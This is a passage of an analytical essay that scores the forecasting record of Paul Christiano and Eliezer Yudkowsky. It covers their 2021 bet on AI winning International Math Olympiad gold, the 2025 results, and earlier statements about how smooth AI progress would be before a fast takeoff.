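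Neither could expect to gain much. By their own probabilities, Christiano's expected gain was about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1) and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05 bits.

The result also depended on how much Christiano had prepared. If he had stayed at 4%, a gold medal would have given Yudkowsky a ratio of 4, or two bits. Christiano looked at old problems for a few hours and, without learning anything about AI, raised his estimate, which halved his potential loss to one bit.

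One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Another pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is imperfect evidence about whose model of AI is right. Christiano largely agreed and wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had very careful views on the question. He also invited Yudkowsky to state a figure above 16% beforehand, so that each would gain more from being right. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

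### The 2025 contest

The first serious attempt, in 2024, fell short of gold. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for them, and the computation took two to three days. Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold gave AI a 45% chance of winning gold.

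In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had solved the first five problems. Both scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind's model worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs but did not check how the system had produced them. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs, which Christiano's terms allowed. The Manifold question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

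Neither model solved problem 6. The table below takes its subjects and difficulty ratings from Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). A coach of the US team assigned the ratings, on a scale where 30 is "medium-hard" and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
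| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Problem 6 was not geometry or algebra, so neither of Christiano's exceptions applied and it counts as the hardest problem under his rule. His 4% forecast came out right. The problem was also by far the hardest in fact.

The task in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 IMO Problems/Problem 6* is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Leaving a diagonal uncovered and filling the rest of each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles, but Epoch AI notes that far fewer are enough. No language model found the right number.

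Christiano gets almost no credit for this success, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, the ratio would have been 0.96 ÷ 0.92, or 1.04.

In the 2021 comments, Christiano also guessed that an AI that won gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump right past human level. With those figures, five solved problems would favor Christiano by a factor of 1.6 (0.80 ÷ 0.50) and reduce Yudkowsky's overall gain from a factor of 2 to 1.25. But Yudkowsky never agreed to the 50% figure.

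### How other forecasters did

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky won because he gave it the higher probability. Other people's forecasts show how small the difference between them was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3% and experts in the subject put it at 8.6%.

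| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Credit relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.29 |
| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 3.8 |

Christiano did about as well as the experts. Yudkowsky beat him, but by less than Christiano beat the superforecasters. The reader who said 30% beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. When asked for reasons, the reader gave only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. We can't tell from a single result whether a forecaster had a good model of AI or a lucky hunch.

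Yudkowsky's probability partly reflected his general view, since he expects surprises more often than Christiano does. Christiano accepted that losing would be some evidence that the future is hard to predict, as Yudkowsky claimed, and that his own forecasts were too confident. But a forecaster who expects surprises everywhere will also give higher probabilities to many that never happen, so testing that habit fairly would take many bets.

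### How much the gold medal showed about AI

Epoch AI argues that the 2025 result revealed little about new AI capabilities because of an unlucky mix of problems. An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, and only two other IMO problems since 2000 had been as hard. The other five problems in 2025 were within reach of existing systems. In May, DeepMind had announced that an earlier version of its model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. After the contest, testers found that a publicly available Gemini model could sometimes solve problem 3, the hardest of the five.

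The results therefore placed AI's ability somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, which was already known. But Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models had one submission each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check automatically.

This argument partly supports Christiano, who had worried that a machine would win gold in a lucky year. If the exam had included a second hard problem, the same models might have solved only four, although the threshold for gold would probably have been lower.

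But Epoch AI was comparing the models of July 2025 with those of a few months earlier, while the bet was about progress since 2021. If AI could already solve such problems by the spring of 2025, the gold medal was late evidence of an advance that Christiano had thought unlikely. Before the contest, he acknowledged on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

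He was also wrong about the most likely route to gold. He had worried most that a fairly traditional theorem prover would solve the mechanical problems in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Two language models reached the 2025 gold threshold of 35 points. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a new idea, and the 2025 results are consistent with that.

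### What it showed about takeoff

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would take a gold medal as significant evidence that takeoff depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on the slow, smooth growth of machine learning systems.

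The first of these changes, from 30% to 50%, raises the odds of a fast takeoff by a factor of 2.3, so he must have thought gold 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow takeoff. For his overall probability of gold to be 8%, it would have to be about 13% in the first world and 6% in the second. By the same arithmetic, a failure to win gold would have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

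Yet in the same post Christiano said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous. There was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, and investment had been low. He expects smooth progress in fields where many people are looking for improvements, and theorem proving was not one of them. It also mattered little to the economy, so the bet could not test his forecast of heavy investment in valuable areas.

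These two positions are compatible if the danger comes from neglected areas. A gold medal would suggest that a burst of effort can produce large gains wherever nobody has tried hard. That would make a sudden takeoff more plausible, even if progress in crowded fields stays gradual.

The way the gold came about weakens that inference. OpenAI attributed its result to new general-purpose techniques and said it had done very little work specific to the olympiad. DeepMind did more, giving its model extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. But both companies started from language models, which the industry was already spending huge sums to improve. By 2025 language modeling was one of the most crowded fields in technology, so the result is poor evidence about neglected fields. Christiano's move from 30% to 50% therefore looks too large for what happened,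 although he had committed to roughly that change in advance.

The olympiad scores also don't show an obvious jump. The best AI results went from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. In July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had scored a perfect 42. Three scores on a test that nobody had proposed as a measure of smooth progress are weak evidence for gradualism.

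HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that an American investor who tried the problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI got a perfect 42 points from each. Seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores. A perfect score includes whichever problem Christiano's rule would have picked, so his forecast about the hardest problem would have failed too if it had covered one more contest.

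## What the pessimists expected in the years before a fast takeoff

The olympiad bet gave a clear result because Christiano and Yudkowsky had both written down a probability. On most other questions about the years before takeoff, the pessimists made only general statements, without probabilities. The missing probabilities matter because smooth progress is evidence for the gradualists' view only if the pessimists thought it less likely than the gradualists did.

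### Statements from 2008 to 2018

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a slowly improving AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind, unless it got far more computing power or learned enough AI theory to redesign itself. His view therefore already allowed for a long quiet period. His firm prediction was that once an AI was improving itself, progress would either fade out or explode. He compared the rates in between, which humans would experience as gradual, to a keyhole that a takeoff was unlikely to pass through.

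A hypothetical calculation shows why someone might think a takeoff of one to ten years is unlikely. Suppose a takeoff could last anything from an hour to a century, and every tenfold range of durations is equally likely. A century is about 900,000 hours, so there are about six such ranges. One to ten years is only one of these, so its probability is about 17%. But readers of the post objected that AI does not start at a random point on this scale. Humans would improve it at first, possibly for many years. And if an AI had to be able to rewrite an AI textbook before it could take off, people might have years or decades of warning.

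Yudkowsky declined to predict the shape of the curve. He expected "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights", and thought self-improvement would magnify any unevenness. This forecast was about takeoff itself, so it was consistent with smooth progress beforehand but did not predict it.

Yudkowsky came closer to predicting smooth progress in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that AI seems stuck only to people who picture a scale of intelligence from the village idiot to Einstein. On a longer scale that starts with a rock and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees, he thought AI was moving "at a slow but steady pace".

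He also explained why any particular advance would probably not start a takeoff. Researchers kept building programs that searched more possibilities, or searched more intelligently, than any before them, and none had started one. He therefore gave the next such program much less than a 50% chance, citing Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If there had been 50 such advances (an invented number), the next would have about a 2% chance of starting a takeoff, but the chance that at least one of the next 50 would do so would be about 50%. Someone who reasons this way can expect a takeoff eventually without expecting one in any particular year.

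Yudkowsky left open whether growth would be smooth or "jerky" in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. He also wanted to know what AIs look like just before they take off, but did not expect to find strong data on it. He put little trust in a smooth curve, and used the first nuclear reactor to explain why. In 1942, the neutrons in Enrico Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control. Fermi could keep the pile below the threshold for a runaway reaction because he understood uranium atoms. He could not have found that threshold by extending the graph of past neutron levels.

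Yudkowsky's next major statement, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), opened with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not react. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but the alarm lets people leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as such an alarm for AI. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he warned that people who waited for one would, in the average case, not act until "after it's essentially over".

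This is compatible with either smooth or uneven progress, since people can ignore a steady curve as easily as a jump. One reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

The essay does point to a difference from Christiano, who expected powerful AI to arrive in a world where nearly everyone was already alarmed. In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that the world had been alarmed about Covid too, yet rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He imagined that in the last few years before the end, many people would privately wonder whether he had been right, while public opinion discouraged them from saying so.

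Soares made his main statement in 2018, in a conversation quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. He said that people who used the word "discontinuity" had usually misunderstood him. His main point was that different teams would build AI in different ways and some of the new systems would improve much more steeply than the old ones, not that an AI would leap ahead during its own training. He expected that occasionally a new system would pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon" soon after it started working. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had learned without any massive jump, but DeepMind had taken apart and rebuilt AlphaGo's design, and AlphaZero learned much faster.

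Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she already used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. Soares did expect discontinuities in that sense, but he thought the existing trend could continue smoothly until a system that improved faster arrived. The faster progress since 2024 might be a mild example, if the new reasoning models caused it, though those models took months to pull ahead of the old trend.

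### The shared forecast of 2021

The best evidence that the two sides agreed about the near future comes from the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion. In November 2021 Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as one in which things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world. He added that both of them were likely to predict the next few years by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available".

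Christiano had said something similar two months earlier, in a discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He said that he and Yudkowsky both expected AI to "look kind of like other stuff in the near future", and that each then added the ending he considered natural. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but nothing more dramatic had happened, Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising".

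But Yudkowsky also expected some nasty shocks. In the same exchange he wrote that "sharp jagged rapidly-generalizing things" would happen on the way to the end of the world, and that each would refute some of the then-current arguments for a slow takeoff. He thought Christiano expected trends to stay on course, whereas he thought they might hold or break.

These statements are compatible if Yudkowsky expected some trends to break but did not know which. Suppose he gave each of ten independent trends an 80% chance of holding, and Christiano gave each 95%. Both would predict that each trend would continue, but Yudkowsky would expect two of the ten to break. He would give only an 11% chance that all ten would hold, while Christiano would give 60%. If all ten held, the result would favor Christiano's view by a factor of more than 5 (0.60 ÷ 0.11), but nobody drew up such a list of trends in 2021.

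Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky probably did disagree about the near future. But he wrote that if they agreed, Yudkowsky should not claim credit in five years by saying "and see how much the world looked like I said?"

Those five years ended in November 2026. Measures such as the time horizon had risen faster than the older trends implied, but without a clear jump equal to several years' progress. World output had grown at its usual rate, and takeoff had not happened. If both men would have forecast this by extending trend lines, they gave it the same probability, and the outcome does not favor either of them. Christiano's complaint is therefore correct, but it applies equally to him, because he cannot use five years of steady curves as evidence against someone who was extending the same curves.

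Despite this complaint, either man can still claim credit for a shared forecast over someone who expected AI to stall. Yudkowsky's main boasts in Yudkowsky and Christiano were that he had done better than Hanson, and that he had recognized the importance of AGI before many others concerned about the world's biggest problems.

### Events that Yudkowsky thought had surprised gradualists

Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2", and that Christiano's essay would persuade the same sort of person. He later added EfficientZero, a game-playing program, to this list. If these events were much less likely on a gradualist view than on his, they could outweigh many uneventful years as evidence.

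| Event | Lead over earlier work | Christiano's response |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | About 10 years (Christiano's estimate) | Few people had been working on Go |
| GPT-3 | 1 to 2 years on one test (Barnett's estimate) | Much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's |
| AlphaFold 2 | No estimate | Did not know its uses and guessed that its value was small |
| EfficientZero | Needed about a quarter of the practice (Gwern's estimate) | Normal for a test that few people worked on |

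The Go programs are Yudkowsky's best case. On September 14, 2021, Christiano told him that he was greatly overestimating how far they broke from the trend. Christiano did the calculation a week later (Christiano and colleagues). Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so it came 11 years early. Christiano then allowed for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by the program's games against itself. His estimate of the lead began at about five years and ended at about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

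So AlphaGo Zero was a large trend break by the gradualists' own measure. Yudkowsky called the rise of Go programs from strong amateur to top professional "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". But he also thought that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". Since both sides were surprised, the evidence favors whichever was less surprised, which is hard to judge because neither had written down a probability.

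We can learn less from AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky said it had shocked everyone in protein folding, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Christiano judged surprises by whether a project was worth much more than its research had cost. He didn't know whether AlphaFold 2 was, and neither of them tried to work out its value.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero in November 2021, shortly after it came out. The program learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because DeepMind had put serious effort into similar programs and he considered this kind of learning the main route to AGI.

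Christiano replied that scores on this test had been improving quickly for years. He guessed that the amount of practice needed had fallen fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold improvement did not shock him. Few people had worked on learning from so little play, and combining two existing methods would have beaten the record. The result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had tried about as hard in 2020 and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress.

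Christiano also objected to how Yudkowsky counted surprises. Someone who gives many possible surprises a 10% chance each should expect some of them to happen. To gain credit from them, Yudkowsky would have to give such events more than 10% without losing too much whenever nothing exciting happened. If he gave each one 30% and Christiano gave it 10%, a surprise would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3, and an uneventful result would favor Christiano by 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or 1.29. Between four and five uneventful results, which a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out, would therefore cancel one surprise.

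Yudkowsky sometimes applied the same standard to both sides. Two weeks earlier he had shared a chart he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He now argued that anyone who dismissed EfficientZero should dismiss most of that chart too.

Christiano also said his view would be seriously challenged by an important AI application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. The big commercial successes since then have come from language models, on which companies have spent enormous sums. This challenge has therefore not arisen, but Yudkowsky's view also allowed for that outcome.

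Others also questioned Yudkowsky's claimed record. One reader of Christiano and colleagues summed up Christiano's frustration by saying that Yudkowsky should either stop treating AlphaGo as a success for his view or offer bets on similar events. In June 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued more broadly that people who trusted Yudkowsky's forecasts should also count his dramatic early failures. Around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, and in 2001 he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI around 2010. He was in his early twenties or younger and later disowned much of his writing from then, so these failures are weak evidence about his current view of takeoff, but they belong in any general record of his forecasts.

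### The search for bets

Christiano wanted to replace such arguments with bets. He offered to let Yudkowsky choose any subject related to AI, science or technology. He suspected that Yudkowsky's view implied bad predictions about ordinary events, but admitted that hindsight might be biasing him.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed on. Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims were about what happens after an AI has risen far beyond human level. He expected it to be very hard to find an event in the next five years that he thought was 75% likely and Christiano thought was 25% likely. He also doubted that anyone can see far enough ahead to rule much out. In his experience, skeptics say that something is five, ten or twenty years away until about two years before it happens.

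Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed machine translation. Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would roughly double each year, rather than grow tenfold. Yudkowsky could imagine large jumps in the number of users but was much less sure that anyone could charge high prices for it. They also discussed romantic chatbots, which Yudkowsky expected to earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could go anywhere, though he thought they might already have passed that level in China. Christiano wanted to forecast revenue, while Yudkowsky was more interested in what the systems could do.

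Bets on unlikely events also take a long time to settle a disagreement. Christiano considered eight separate events to which he gave 4% each and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none happened, the best result for Christiano, a bystander's odds in his favor would only about double, since (0.96 ÷ 0.88)^8 is about 2. If exactly one happened, the odds would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano get around the problem by publishing his own view of the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed, they would have something to bet on, and if not, Christiano would still get credit for being right. Yudkowsky compared this to his own attempts to write a book on basic macroeconomics, which would be useful even if nobody argued with it. He gave Dario Amodei some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which Amodei had worked on at OpenAI and had clearly predicted. But he did not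 think it was enough for Christiano to say afterwards that he had not been surprised.

Christiano answered that his predictions all felt boring to him. If he published twenty forecasts of things that probably would not happen and two of them happened, how would that help anyone decide whether to listen to Yudkowsky? The arithmetic supports him. Suppose he had given each event 5%:

| Yudkowsky's probability for each event | What two events in twenty would show |
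|---|---|
| 10% | Favors Yudkowsky by 1.5 |
| 20% | Favors Christiano by 1.4 |
| 30% | Favors Christiano by 6.8 |

The same result can favor either Christiano or Yudkowsky, depending on how likely Yudkowsky had thought it was, which only he could say. Even if only Christiano had published forecasts, they would have shown whether his 5% events happen about 5% of the time and stopped him from adjusting his memory of what he had expected. So Yudkowsky's advice was good for testing Christiano's judgment, but following it could not have settled their dispute. Yudkowsky said he was also trying to write his own forecast for the next five years, and having both would have been far more useful than having either one.

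### Predicting smooth progress and surviving it

People predicted smooth progress if they gave that outcome most of the probability. People who spread their probability across smooth progress and other outcomes can truthfully say that smooth progress didn't contradict them, but they should get less credit than anyone who made the narrower forecast.

Suppose an AI test is scored from 0 to 100. A gradualist extends the trend and gives an 80% chance that next year's best score will be between 60 and 70. A pessimist thinks anything could happen and gives each ten-point range 10%. If the score is 65, the gradualist's credit is 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8, even though the pessimist never ruled that score out. If the score is 95, the pessimist's credit is 0.10 ÷ 0.022, or about 4.5, because the gradualist spread the remaining 20% over the other nine ranges, at about 2.2% each. A broad forecast loses a little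 credit whenever the trend holds but is protected when it breaks.

Yudkowsky accepted this rule in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he proposed giving more weight to theories that had concentrated their probability on the curve later observed. He also warned that anyone who calls the subject unknowable may score fewer points than they could.

Under the rule, he cannot use both of his defenses for the same trend. If he extrapolated the trend as confidently as Christiano did, he loses nothing when it continues, but he was just as surprised as Christiano when it broke. If he gave breaks a much higher probability, he deserves credit for AlphaGo but should lose some for each of the many trends that held. Because he seldom gave numbers, readers can see him as a confident extrapolator after a quiet year and as someone who predicted jumps after a breakthrough.

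In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separated "easy calls" about where AI is heading from "hard calls" about when and how it will get there. If a forecast covers only where AI will end up, smooth progress in the years before then cannot refute it, nor can a sudden breakthrough confirm it.
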